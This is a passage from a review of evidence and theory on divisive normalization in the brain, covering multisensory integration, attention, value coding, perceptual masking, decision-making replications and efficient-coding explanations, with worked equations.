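Next to MT is an area called MSTd, where many neurons respond both to the visual motion that an animal sees as it moves and to signals from the balance organs of the inner ear. Ohshiro, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2011), in *A normalization model of multisensory integration*, proposed that neurons of this kind add their inputs from two senses, raise the total to a power and divide by the average activity of all the multisensory neurons:

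$$R=\frac{(d_1I_1+d_2I_2)^n}{\alpha^n+\frac{1}{N}\sum_j E_j^{\,n}}$$

$I_1$ and $I_2$ are the inputs from the two senses, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are fixed weights that differ from neuron to neuron, $\alpha$ is the semi-saturation constant, and $E_j$ is the weighted sum for neuron $j$.

The model explains inverse effectiveness, the pattern in which combining two senses helps most when both signals are weak. Suppose $n=2$, $\alpha=10$, both weights are 1 and the average neuron receives the same drive as the recorded one. Two inputs of 1 then evoke almost twice the sum of the separate responses, because doubling the drive quadruples the numerator but barely changes the denominator. With two inputs of 40, the denominator grows almost as much as the numerator, so the combined response is only about half the sum.

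A single neuron that squares its input and then saturates could show much the same pattern, so Ohshiro and colleagues looked for a prediction that would distinguish normalization from this explanation. In their model, a weak stimulus for one sense can excite a neuron when presented alone but reduce its response to a strong stimulus for the other sense. A rival network they simulated, which used subtractive inhibition, produced this suppression only when the weaker stimulus no longer excited the neuron on its own.

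The 2011 comparisons used existing recordings from the superior colliculus of cats, a midbrain area that helps direct the eyes and head, and from two areas of macaque cortex. The team adjusted some constants by hand, so these fits are less convincing than the prediction. The model also reproduced an odd result from MSTd, where neurons seem to give visual input more weight as it becomes more reliable. In the model, the weights $d_1$ and $d_2$ stay fixed and the denominator produces the shift. Ohshiro and colleagues acknowledge that other models with saturation could also predict this shift.

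Their simulations also show that a test can easily miss normalization. At any one level of visual reliability, a plain weighted sum of the two single-sense responses explained 96% to 98% of the variance in the model neurons' responses, even though every neuron performed a division. *The computational rules of cross-modality suppression in the visual posterior sylvian area* (2023) reports something similar in real neurons. Weighted sums fitted single neurons well in MSTd and in a second area that combines vision and balance, and a normalization model captured most of the interactions. To distinguish the two models, experimenters have to vary stimulus strength while keeping the constants fixed.

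The same three researchers tested their main prediction in macaques and published the result in 2017. As predicted, a stimulus that excited many MSTd neurons on its own suppressed their responses when combined with another. Neurons in MT, which respond to visual motion but not to balance signals, did not show this suppression. Normalization also fitted the population's responses better than subtractive inhibition did.

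This is among the best evidence outside V1, because the team had published the prediction six years earlier and a specific rival model predicted a different result. But it doesn't establish that the brain needs division to combine the senses. *Beyond Divisive Normalization* (2025) proposes feedforward networks as an alternative for combining signals that use different spatial coordinates.

### Reward and memory

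In areas concerned with decisions, the driving input can be a value instead of a stimulus. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011) recorded from the lateral intraparietal area of monkeys, which helps to select targets for eye movements. The monkeys looked at targets that earned different amounts of reward. A neuron fired more when the target in its own part of space was worth more, and less when targets elsewhere were worth more. The team described this with

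$$R=\gamma\,\frac{V+\beta}{\sigma+V+V_o}$$

where $V$ is the value of the neuron's own target, $V_o$ is the total value of the others and $\beta$ is a baseline. If $\gamma=100$, $\sigma=100$ and $\beta=0$, a target worth 100 units evokes 50 spikes per second when shown alone and 25 when the other targets are worth 200. The other targets lay outside the neuron's response field, so their effect resembles surround suppression in V1.

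Louie and Glimcher (2019), in *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience*, extend normalization beyond early sensory processing to functions including attention, the combining of senses, and valuation. Results from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area important for economic choice, are mixed. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that neurons there which encode the value of one juice typically respond the same way whatever other juice is on offer. If their responses were divided by the value of all the options, a better alternative should have lowered them.

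In 2018, Yamada and colleagues found normalized value signals in the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex, but only when monkeys could choose freely between two rewarded options. When only one option carried a reward, the normalization model performed poorly. Louie and Glimcher co-authored both positive studies, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

In 2021 Hahn and colleagues compared working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds, in two distantly related species, carrion crows and macaques. They trained crows on a task developed for macaques, in which the animal remembers several coloured squares and then detects a change in one. They recorded from a region of the crow's brain that plays a role similar to the monkey's prefrontal cortex. As the number of squares grew, neurons carried less information about each one, in almost the same way in crows as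 in monkeys. The team concluded that both animals use divisive normalization.

Birds lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, so finding the same computation in both would fit the idea that different circuits can perform division. But the evidence for division is indirect, because subtractive inhibition between remembered items would also reduce the activity for each item as their number grew. Experimenters could distinguish division from subtraction by varying the strength of each item, such as its contrast, as well as the number of items.

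### Attention as a change in the input

Attention usually makes neurons respond more strongly to the attended stimulus. In some early experiments it changed the contrast gain, and in others the response gain. Reynolds and Heeger proposed in 2009 that a single mechanism causes both effects. In their normalization model of attention, attention multiplies the driving input before the division, so it raises both the numerator for a neuron responding to the attended stimulus and that neuron's contribution to the normalization pool.

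The outcome depends on how much of the active pool attention reaches. Suppose attention multiplies the drive, after the exponent, by a factor $a$, and a fraction $f$ of the active pool lies in the attended region. For a neuron in that region,

$$R=\gamma\,\frac{a\,c^{\,n}}{\sigma^n+(1-f+fa)\,c^{\,n}}$$

When a small stimulus lies inside a broad attended region, $f$ is 1. Dividing the top and bottom by $a$ then leaves the original equation with a smaller semi-saturation constant, which is a change in contrast gain. When attention covers only a small part of a large stimulus, $f$ is close to 0. The denominator then hardly changes and every response grows by the factor $a$, which is a change in response gain. With $a=2$, the neuron from the earlier worked examples ($\gamma=100$, $\sigma=20\%$, $n=2$) gives these rates, in spikes per second:

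| Contrast | No attention | Small stimulus, broad attention ($f=1$) | Intermediate ($f=0.5$) | Large stimulus, narrow attention ($f=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 33 | 36 | 40 |
| 20% | 50 | 67 | 80 | 100 |
| 40% | 80 | 89 | 114 | 160 |
| 80% | 94 | 97 | 128 | 188 |

The model also explains why attention has larger effects when two stimuli share a receptive field. In the earlier example with $n=1$, a strong and a weak driver together evoked 48 spikes per second. With $a=2$, attending to the strong driver raises this to 63 and attending to the weak one lowers it to 40, so the first response is more than 50% larger than the second. When the strong driver appears alone, attending to it raises the response from 67 to 80, an increase of only about 20%.

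*A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* tested a closely related model on MT neurons in one monkey. In one task, the monkey shifted attention between two patterns inside a neuron's receptive field, one moving in the neuron's preferred direction and the other in the opposite direction. In the other task, the monkey attended to a distant location while the contrasts of the two patterns varied, which allowed normalization to be measured separately from attention. The model accounted well for the responses in both tasks. Ni, Ray and Maunsell reported in 2012 that attention had a larger effect on MT neurons with stronger normalization.

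Verhoef and Maunsell (2016) recorded from neurons in area V4 while monkeys shifted attention among stimuli in and around the receptive field (*Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround*). The effects of attention varied widely between neurons. A normalization model could explain the differences if attention multiplied both excitation and suppression, and each of these varied with stimulus location.

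Other recordings are evidence against the model. An earlier study of V4 by Ghose and Maunsell found that attention acted through normalization in fewer than 40% of neurons. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* compared 18 models on 105 neurons recorded while two monkeys watched for a small change in brightness on a bar. For 69 of the neurons, the best model was one in which attention bypassed the denominator. In 59 of those, attention added to the response instead of multiplying it.

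The same V1 recordings gave mixed results on whether surround suppression and attention affect the same neurons. With the surround bars present, neurons that the surround suppressed more also gained more from attention (correlation 0.43). Without the bars, the correlation was slightly negative and not significant. The team used a single contrast, so the experiment could not test the predicted switch between contrast gain and response gain. The model's best results in MT come from experiments that place two stimuli in one receptive field and have the monkey attend to one of them, but V1 receptive fields are too small to hold two stimuli that a monkey can attend to separately. The model is therefore well supported as an account of competition between stimuli within a receptive field, but much less so as a general account of attention.

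### Division inherited from earlier areas

A neuron can appear to normalize its input when an earlier area has already done so. In the worked example of a plaid made of two 40% gratings, each grating alone evokes 80 spikes per second from the V1 neurons that prefer it, but only 44 when the two appear together. A neuron in a later area that only adds the responses of both groups receives 80 spikes per second for either grating and 88 for the plaid. Because of the normalization in V1, its response to the plaid is 55% of the sum of its responses to each grating alone.

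Placing the two stimuli in different parts of a large receptive field weakens this objection, because distant stimuli activate different V1 neurons, but doesn't remove it, because V1 neurons also have suppressive surrounds. Yao (2023), in *Modeling Spatial Integration and Normalization Underlying Motion Processing in Receptive Fields*, built a model of MT that passes moving images through simulated V1 neurons. Surround suppression in V1, uneven weighting of the signals arriving in MT and a nonlinear step in combining them largely explained how MT neurons respond to two separate stimuli. Yao concluded that a normalization pool of MT neurons was less likely to play a role.

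That conclusion comes from simulation, so it shows that an MT pool may be unnecessary but doesn't rule one out. It also suggests another explanation for Cherian's result. If MT neurons weight their V1 inputs unevenly across the receptive field, a stimulus's position would affect how strongly it competes, wherever the division takes place. Recording from V1 and MT during the same two-stimulus experiment would show how much of the shortfall is already present in the V1 input.

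In the fly experiments, Olsen and colleagues measured the input directly, so they could tell whether the suppression was inherited from it. Pentyl acetate suppressed projection neurons in the VM7 and DL5 glomeruli without activating the sensory neurons that drive them. In MSTd, suppression between visual and vestibular signals can't come from an area that receives only one of them, and MT neurons did not show it. MSTd could still inherit it from another area that combines both.

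In the auditory system, normalization builds up in stages, starting before the cortex. Rabinowitz and colleagues reported in 2013 that adaptation to contrast in ferrets is stronger in the cortex than in the midbrain, and stronger in the midbrain than a model of the auditory nerve predicts. Similar measurements along the pathways for value and working memory would show whether the parietal and prefrontal effects arise locally.

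### Missing rivals and missing failures

A good fit is weak evidence for division if the only alternative tested is a model without any suppression. Shahidi and colleagues found that adding subtraction improved predictions in 97% of retinal cells and adding division improved them in 96%. If they had tested only division, they would have reported success in nearly every cell. Many studies of normalization make roughly this comparison between division and no suppression, so their high percentages of explained variance mainly show that some suppression exists.

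Publication bias probably makes the evidence for normalization look more consistent than it is. A laboratory that fits the equation to recordings from a new area and gets a poor fit has little reason to report it, and may instead publish another model that worked. The number of such attempts is unknown. Most published failures come from studies of broader questions, such as how a neuron encodes value or which of 18 models best describes attention. The number of areas with reported normalization is therefore a poor measure of how common it is.

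The grades below give most weight to tests in which experimenters controlled the normalization pool separately from the driving input and compared division with a credible alternative.

| Case | Normalization pool | Main doubt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly antennal lobe | All odour-sensing neurons | Detailed tests in only two glomeruli | Strong |
| Vision and balance in macaque MSTd | Neurons driven by either sense | Could come from another multisensory area | Fairly strong |
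| Cat LGN | Contrast around the receptive field | May partly come from the retina | Moderate |
| Ferret auditory cortex | Recent sound contrast, mainly at nearby frequencies | Partly inherited; input and pool varied together | Moderate |
| Macaque MT | Other stimuli in the receptive field | V1 may do much of the division | Moderate for the effect, weak for a pool in MT |
| Reward value in macaque parietal cortex | Values of all the targets | Orbitofrontal results conflict | Moderate |
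| Retinal ganglion cells | Not tested separately from the input | Subtraction does about as well | Mixed |
| Working memory in crows and macaques | Other remembered items | Subtractive competition could look similar | Weak |
| Fruit fly navigation | All neurons that represent the goal | No recordings | Very weak |

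## Evidence from perception and choice

A neural model describes firing rates, so to test it against judgements recorded in a behavioural experiment, researchers have to add an assumption about how neural activity becomes a judgement. The experiment then tests the model and the assumption together.

Researchers commonly assume that people notice a faint pattern when it changes a neuron's firing by more than the usual random variation. If the change has to be 5 spikes per second, the neuron from the earlier worked examples ($\gamma=100$, $\sigma=20\%$, $n=2$) needs a grating of 4.6% contrast. Adding a mask of 40% contrast at right angles raises this to 10.3%, so the mask more than doubles the threshold without exciting the neuron.

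A mask with the same orientation as the target excites the neuron, so the observer has to detect a rise above the rate that the mask evokes alone. A 40% mask makes the neuron fire at 80 spikes per second, and the target needs 7.6% contrast to raise that to 85. But real neurons vary more when they fire faster. If the observer therefore needs 10 extra spikes per second, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the neuron's contrast curve is the same.

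### Masks and surrounds

Masks with orientations far from the target's are the most informative. Psychophysicists, who study perception by measuring thresholds, describe early vision as a set of channels, each a group of neurons with similar preferences. In the standard model before 1994, a channel compressed only its own excitation, so a mask that didn't excite the channel should not have affected the target's threshold. John Foley tested this in 1994 with small patches of grating and masks of several orientations, and found that even masks far from the target's orientation raised thresholds. He replaced the compression with division by the sum of a constant and inhibitory signals from many orientations, which is essentially Heeger's equation, supported by human thresholds.

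Surrounds affect how strong a contrast looks. Here the usual assumption is that two patches look alike when they evoke equal responses. If a surround adds an amount $s$ to the denominator, a patch of contrast $c$ should match an isolated patch of contrast $c'$, where

$$\frac{c'^2}{\sigma^2+c'^2}=\frac{c^2}{\sigma^2+s+c^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c'=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s}}\,c$$

With $\sigma=20\%$ and $s=1200$, every patch should look half as strong as it is. Charles Chubb, George Sperling and Joshua Solomon demonstrated this fading in 1989. Inside a high-contrast surround, the bright points of a textured patch looked dimmer and its dark points looked lighter. In 2001 Jing Xing and Heeger measured both suppression and enhancement by surrounds. The basic equation can't explain the enhancement or surround facilitation in V1.

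The basic equation predicts that the same surround can make a strong patch look fainter and yet make small changes in its contrast easier to see, provided the neuron's variability stays constant. If the patch has 40% contrast and the surround adds 1600 to the denominator, the neuron's response drops from 80 to 44 spikes per second, where its curve is steeper. Adding 5 spikes per second then takes another 4.2 percentage points of contrast, compared with 7.6 without the surround.

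Models of masking usually give the numerator a larger exponent than the denominator, so that the response never levels off completely. Hassan, Wichmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, reasoning that a channel contains neurons with different semi-saturation constants. They studied how far the normalization pool extends across the visual field in people.

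The target was a small patch of vertical grating in the middle of a larger mask with the same orientation and bar width. Seven observers reported which of two masks contained the target. The masks had 15% or 40% contrast and came in eight sizes, the smallest matching the target. The width of the bars also varied, and the stimuli appeared at the centre of gaze and at 5° and 10° away from it. Each observer completed 14,400 trials.

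To turn responses into answers, the team assumed that the channel's response carries random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ and that the observer picks the larger of the two responses. The probability of a correct answer is then

$$P=\lambda+(1-2\lambda)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_t-\mu_m}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\mu_m$ are the average responses with and without the target, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lambda$ allows for careless errors. Letting the noise grow with the response improved the fit slightly without changing the results much.

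Away from the centre of gaze, thresholds rose as the mask widened and then levelled off, as expected once the mask covers the pool. The fitted pool was bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.65° for gratings with one cycle (a light and a dark bar) per degree, 0.32° for two cycles and 0.16° for four, or about 0.65 of a cycle in each case. The team estimated that the pool is nearly twice as wide as the receptive field. This ratio is smaller than the average of about three that Cavanaugh and colleagues found in macaques, but within the range they found across neurons.

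The pool was also the same size in degrees at 5° and 10° eccentricity, although a degree of the visual field takes up about 1.5 times as much cortex at 5°. A pool that covered a fixed distance on the cortical surface would have spanned more degrees at 10°.

At the centre of gaze, the size of the mask had almost no effect. Masking still occurred, since thresholds were 1.4 times as high with the 40% masks as with the 15% ones. The pool there may be so small that the target already fills it, or sensitivity may fall off so steeply that the outer part of the mask contributes little. Observers saw the central stimuli one after the other and those away from the centre side by side, but a control test on one author suggests that this difference does not explain the result. Hassan and colleagues left the central data out of their fits, so the estimate of 0.65 of a cycle applies only to vision away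 from the centre.

All the models compared include division, so the experiment doesn't test division against subtraction or any other form of suppression. If early vision normalizes, the experiment is a good measurement of the normalization pool's size.

### Suppression and facilitation in one model

Large moving patterns are harder to judge than small ones at high contrast, but easier at low contrast. Many researchers attributed the first effect to inhibition and the second to excitation or to receptive fields that expand at low contrast. Schallmo and colleagues, in *Suppression and facilitation of human neural responses*, argued that a single normalization computation explains both effects.

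Ten people judged whether a grating drifted left or right. It was 1°, 2° or 12° across and had 3% or 98% contrast, and the team measured how long it had to stay on the screen for 80% correct answers. Their model is

$$R=\frac{E}{S+\sigma},\qquad \text{threshold}=\frac{\text{criterion}}{R}$$

where $E$ is the excitatory drive and $S$ is the suppressive drive, which covers a wider area. As in the earlier example of a widening patch, the response peaks at a larger size when contrast is low. The same widening can therefore raise the response to a faint grating, so that the person needs less time, and lower the response to a strong one.

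The model reproduced the pattern, but the team set its constants by hand and typically used a lower criterion for low-contrast gratings than for high-contrast ones. The fit is therefore evidence about the effect of size at each contrast, but much weaker evidence about how thresholds compare between contrasts.

Brain scans of the same people fitted the account fairly well. In the human counterpart of MT, widening the grating raised the signal at low contrast and lowered it at high contrast. Earlier visual areas showed strong suppression but no facilitation, so at least some of MT's suppression could come from them.

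The assumption about judgement matters more for the team's results on lorazepam and GABA. Lorazepam, the sedative that weakened suppression, did so mainly by raising thresholds for the smaller gratings. The model can reproduce this with a weaker input, which reduces $E$ and $S$ together. That makes little difference for a large grating, because $S$ is much bigger than $\sigma$, but lowers the response to a small one. People with more GABA in the region around MT had lower thresholds overall (a correlation of −0.46, not corrected for multiple comparisons). The team suggested that these people use a lower criterion. Halving the criterion would cut thresholds of 20 and 50 milliseconds to 10 and 25 and leave their ratio unchanged. Both explanations are plausible, but the team proposed them after seeing the results, and neither involves a change in the normalization pool.

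*Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* (Peiso, Palmer and Shevell, 2026) combines normalization with several other mechanisms to model binocular rivalry, the alternation people see when each eye receives a different image. When several rivalling patches are on the screen, people sometimes see them all in the same colour and sometimes in different colours. The model divides the signal for each colour in the rivalling patches by the total for that colour in the whole display. If red contributes 4 units in the patches and 4 more elsewhere, its normalized signal is 0.5, and if it appears only in the patches, its normalized signal is 1. The model then adds noise, attention, winner-take-all competition, adaptation and recovery, so a match between the model and the reports of five observers provides little evidence about the division alone.

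### Autism and schizophrenia

Researchers have used the moving-grating task to study autism, schizophrenia, depression, migraine and several other conditions, often interpreting a smaller effect of grating size as a sign of weaker inhibition. Schallmo and colleagues argue that the drug results don't support this inference.

Ari Rosenberg, Jaclyn Patterson and Dora Angelaki proposed in 2015 that weaker normalization underlies some features of autism. In their simulations, it accounted for reports that autistic people can be unusually good at judging the direction of moving gratings. Sander Van de Cruys and colleagues tested the proposal directly by measuring a tilt illusion that cross-orientation suppression should produce. In 2018 they reported that the illusion was as strong in autistic adults as in others, though each group had only about a dozen people. In *Weaker neural suppression in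 autism* (2020), Schallmo's group did find reduced suppression in scans and behaviour, but their preferred model kept normalization intact and explained the reduction by narrowing the region that attention enhances.

The best-known result for schizophrenia comes from a 2005 study by Steven Dakin and colleagues. A high-contrast surround distorted the apparent contrast of a central patch less for people with chronic schizophrenia than for others, so the patients judged the patch more accurately. General inattention is unlikely to improve accuracy, so this result is stronger than most comparisons of patients with controls. It is consistent with weaker surround suppression, but it can't show whether the normalization pool, its input or something else has changed.

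### A poor third option

Recordings from monkey parietal cortex suggested that the brain divides the value of each option by the total value of the options on offer. If choices depend on those divided values, adding an unwanted option could change how people choose between two good ones.

Suppose someone values three snacks at 10, 8 and 2. Dividing each value by the total of 20 gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. If the third snack is worth 6 instead, the total is 24 and the divided values of the best two are 0.42 and 0.33. The best snack's lead over the second shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. With random noise of 0.1 on each divided value, the person would rank the best two correctly 76% of the time in the first case and 72% in the second.

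The effect depends on noise entering after the division. If the noise came before, the division would shrink it along with the lead, and the person would be right equally often in both cases.

*Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making* (Louie, Khaw and Glimcher, 2013) reported that when humans and monkeys chose among three options, the more valuable the third option was, the less reliably they chose the better of the other two. Standard theories of rational choice exclude this effect, because the relative preference for two options should not depend on a third. *How does value distract?*, by Summerfield and Dumbalska, explains that the 2013 paper was influential because it connected irrational choices to a known operation of neural circuits, and also mentions support from judgements of facial attractiveness.

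### The failed replication

Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, repeated the human experiment with 102 participants in the main analysis, then ran an eye-tracking version with 37. They preregistered their plans and consulted the original team. Neither experiment showed the effect. In the direct replication, the standardized regression weights were 1.11 for the best snack, −0.81 for the second-best and −0.01 for the third.

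A null result can mean that an experiment was too small, so the team simulated choosers who normalized. The main tests detected the effect in 85% to 87% of the simulated experiments.

They also found a problem in the original measure, which divided the third option's value by the average of the other two. Suppose the third snack is worth 1 and the other two are each worth more. For a score of 0.8, the other two must add up to 2.5, so they can differ by at most 0.5. For a score of 0.4, they must add up to 5 and can differ by as much as 3. High scores therefore tend to come with harder choices, because the two better snacks are closer in value. In simulations without any normalization, a simple comparison of high and low scores found a false effect 27% of the time. A regression that also included the values of the two better snacks did so about 3% of the time, so the flaw doesn't discredit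 every analysis that uses the measure.

Pooling everyone's choices into one analysis was also risky. One extra participant valued nearly all the poor snacks at zero and picked the best snack 95% of the time. Including this person made the predicted effect statistically significant in one pooled analysis. Pooling the eye-tracking data gave a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Gluth and colleagues proposed that the third option matters because it attracts attention. In their model, people build up evidence for each option over time, faster for the one they are looking at, and they look more at valuable options. Eye movements were consistent with this. People looked equally at good and bad third options at first, but looked away from the bad ones sooner. Decisions also took longer when the third option was better, an effect missing from the 2013 report.

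Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied in the same journal later in 2020 that normalization does influence such decisions. They based this on fitting a full model of choice, similar to the one in *Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, which builds the division into a standard economic model of the probability of choosing each option. This uses more of the data than a single regression weight. But the result depends on whether the fitted strength of normalization is allowed to be negative. If it isn't, random variation can only push estimates up from zero, so some participants will seem to normalize by chance. In the eye-tracking experiment, Gluth and colleagues had found that a model with normalization fitted significantly better than one without it for only 2 of 37 people.

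The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Gluth's team accept that the value of a third option affects decisions, and they did not challenge the monkey data. The team behind the original study helped to plan the replication. Summerfield and Dumbalska note that the attention account does not easily explain the monkey data, because the monkeys chose about ten times faster than people and showed a larger effect. The two sides still disagree about how to analyse the human choices and what those choices imply about divisive normalization.

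### Later tests

Some experiments have found that a valuable third option makes choices more accurate. Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp (2018), in *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, could not reproduce this improvement in four experiments with 147 people and concluded that the third option captures attention and reduces accuracy. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reanalysed their data and reported both effects, each dominating for different combinations of values. If a model allows for both effects, a rise in accuracy no longer counts against normalization, and tests must instead examine which combinations of values produce each effect.

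*Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* reports that stimulating parietal cortex disrupted the harmful effect of a third option on choice. This links the effect to roughly the region where monkey neurons encode divisively normalized values. But that region also helps direct attention, so the result doesn't favour divisive normalization over Gluth's attention-based account.

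Range normalization, which places each value on a scale from the worst option to the best, may be a stronger rival to divisive normalization. Suppose a third option worth 6 is added to two worth 10 and 2. Range normalization keeps the best option at 1 and the worst at 0, whereas dividing each value by the sum of all the values lowers the best option from 0.83 to 0.56. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* tested both models on people who learned the values of options by trial and error. Divisive normalization fit their learned values poorly, and range normalization fit better, though not perfectly.

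In *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb (2019) added an extra decoy (an option meant to influence the choice between the others) whose qualities lay within the existing range. On average, people chose the target less often, which range normalization can't explain because the range had not changed. Individuals varied a great deal. Learning from rewards and comparing described products may involve different rules. *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* describes the direction and reliability of these effects as still controversial, and notes that some reversed on reanalysis.

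Evidence from human choice could have added the most to the case that divisive normalization is a recurring computation. Masking and apparent contrast probably reflect division in the same early visual areas where researchers have already recorded it, so counting them as further instances would count the same division twice. However, they make it more likely that this division matters for what people see. A reliable effect of adding a third option would have extended the case to a very different kind of problem, but a decade of experiments has not even settled whether the added option makes people choose worse.

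## Why the same computation might recur, and what its recurrence would explain

Fruit flies and monkeys have very different brains, so if both divide neural responses by pooled activity, the similarity needs an explanation. Evolution often produces similar solutions to similar problems, so theorists have looked for a problem that division solves. Many start from efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons convey as much information as they can with limited resources. In 1961 Horace Barlow argued that early sensory processing does this by removing redundancy, the part of a neuron's signal that other neurons' signals already predict.

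### Linked variances in natural images

Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, used this idea to explain division. They passed photographs through pairs of linear filters resembling V1 receptive fields, and natural sounds through filters resembling those of the inner ear. The outputs of two filters were often uncorrelated, but when one was large, the other was likely to be large too, whether positive or negative. In a photograph of a face, for example, both filters respond strongly around the eyes and weakly in smoother areas.

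Choosing better linear filters doesn't remove this link. It is absent when the input is white noise, so it comes from natural signals and not from the filters. Schwartz and Simoncelli described the variance of one filter's output $L_i$, given the outputs of its neighbours, as

$$\mathrm{var}(L_i)=\sigma^2+\sum_j w_{ij}L_j^2$$

Dividing the squared output by this variance removes the link:

$$R_i=\frac{L_i^2}{\sigma^2+\sum_j w_{ij}L_j^2}$$

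Suppose a filter has one neighbour, with $w=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=50$. The variance, which is also the filter's average squared output, is 100 when the neighbour's output is 10 and 850 when it is 40. After the division, the average is 1 in both cases, so the neighbour's activity no longer predicts the size of the response.

The result is a normalization equation with an exponent of 2, in which each constant describes a property of natural signals. The weights measure how strongly two filters are linked, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that can't be predicted from the neighbours. Schwartz and Simoncelli calculated the weights from their images and sounds and then held them fixed. To compare the model with a particular neuron, they adjusted only $\sigma$ and the overall scale.

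The weights explained why a surround grating suppresses a V1 neuron more when it is parallel to the central grating than when it is perpendicular. Contours tend to continue across an image, so neighbouring filters with the same orientation are often active together and get large weights, whereas an untuned pool would predict no difference. The same method, applied to sounds, reproduced a pattern in the auditory nerve, where a second tone suppresses a fibre more if its frequency is close to the one the fibre prefers. These matches are good evidence for the theory because the weights did not come from recordings of neurons, although the comparisons used individual cells that Schwartz and Simoncelli considered typical.

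The derived equation excludes a filter's own output from its pool, because the pool is used to predict that output from the outputs of other filters. The standard equation includes the neuron's own input in the pool, which keeps its response below a maximum but also leaves some redundancy. For example, if the responses of a population add up to less than 1 and one neuron's response is 0.9, the rest must all be below 0.1, so one response still helps to predict the others.

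Lyu (2010), in *Divisive Normalization*, showed that for one statistical model of natural signals, division approximates the transformation that would remove all dependence. Sinz and Bethge (2013), in *What is the limit of redundancy reduction with divisive normalization?*, proved that the approximation can't be perfect, because saturating responses always keep some redundancy.

### Inputs for which division is the best code

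These papers assume a model of natural signals and examine how well division suits it. In *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, Bucher and Brandenburger (2022) instead started from division and looked for the inputs it suits best.

The argument is easiest to follow for one neuron. If noise is low, a neuron with a limited range of firing rates conveys the most information when it uses every rate equally often. Its rate should then be proportional to the share of inputs that are weaker than the current one. For the standard contrast curve to have this property, the share of inputs weaker than $x$ must be

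$$F(x)=\frac{x^n}{\sigma^n+x^n}$$

This is a type of Pareto distribution, in which very strong inputs are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The neuron from the earlier worked examples, with $\sigma=20$ and $n=2$, fires at 50, 80 and 94% of its maximum for inputs of 20, 40 and 80. Its curve would be the best code if 50, 80 and 94% of all inputs were weaker than 20, 40 and 80, respectively.

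For $N$ inputs, Bucher and Brandenburger proved that normalization is efficient if and only if the probability that every input $x_i$ exceeds a value $s_i$ is

$$P(x_1>s_1,\dots,x_N>s_N)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_i (s_i/a_i)^{\beta}}$$

where $a_i$ is the typical size of input $i$ and $\beta$ sets how heavy the tail is. The exponent $n$ in the normalization equation must also equal $\beta$, and each input's pool weight must be $(\sigma/a_i)^n$, so inputs that are usually large count for less.

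The proof assumes that noise is low and enters after the division, and that all neurons share the same pool weights. This version also assumes that high firing rates use no more energy than low ones. It compares normalization only with codes that keep the weighted sum of all firing rates below a fixed limit, which favours normalization because it automatically keeps the sum below such a limit. If the only limit were a maximum rate for each neuron, the best code would make the neurons independent, which normalization can't do. A limit on total firing is plausible, since spikes use energy, but the proof assumes the limit rather than deriving it.

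Bucher and Brandenburger also fitted their distribution to the outputs of two filters with perpendicular orientations for 100 natural images. On average it fitted better than a common alternative, the bivariate t-distribution. The average $\beta$ was 1.2, which they describe as comparable to the exponents Busse and colleagues measured in cat V1. The comparison holds for population responses, but the individual neurons in Busse and colleagues' study had a median exponent of 2.2.

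Other codes can be equally efficient for Pareto inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that evolution had to arrive at division. It also explains a single normalization stage better than a series of them. Bucher and Brandenburger acknowledge that normalizing Pareto inputs produces outputs that are no longer Pareto. The theorem therefore gives no reason for the next stage to normalize again, yet the visual pathway appears to normalize in the retina, the LGN and V1.

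Another weakness is that it assumes neurons share a normalization pool. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* found that V1 neurons with different preferred orientations have different pools, as the argument from linked variances requires.

### Benefits that don't single out the equation

Iyer and Burge (2019), in *The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons*, started with divisive normalization and measured how it affects a neuron's ability to tell two random natural images apart. If the noise is fixed, this ability depends on the spread and shape of the distribution of the neuron's responses across images. For a Gaussian distribution, the average separation between two images is $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13, times the ratio of the responses' standard deviation to that of the noise. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer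 tails, the factor is about 1.06.

Dividing a neuron's response by the contrast of the features it prefers gave nearly bell-shaped response distributions. These were equally wide for neurons that prefer fine features and neurons that prefer coarse ones, and discrimination was close to the best possible. This is a reason for the normalization pool to be tuned to the neuron's preferred features, but any other operation that gave the same response distributions would bring the same benefit.

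A 2025 analysis by Lian and Burkitt connects normalization to two theories of how neurons learn their receptive fields. In sparse coding, a network represents each input with as few active neurons as possible. In predictive coding, higher stages predict the activity of lower ones, and only the errors travel upwards. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, combined the two in a network where each neuron pays a penalty $H(s)$ for its response $s$. With a single neuron and an input $x$, the network settles where the prediction error equals the penalty, $x-s=H(s)$. It follows the normalization equation exactly if

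$$H(s)=\sigma\left(\frac{\gamma}{s}-1\right)^{-1/n}-s$$

With $\gamma=3$, $\sigma=2$ and $n=2$, an input of 2 produces a response of 1.5, so the penalty must be 0.5. An input of 10 produces 2.9, so the penalty must be 7.1. The network could produce any steadily rising response curve if the penalty were set to the difference between the input and the desired response. The match therefore shows that sparse and predictive coding are compatible with normalization, but not that they lead to it.

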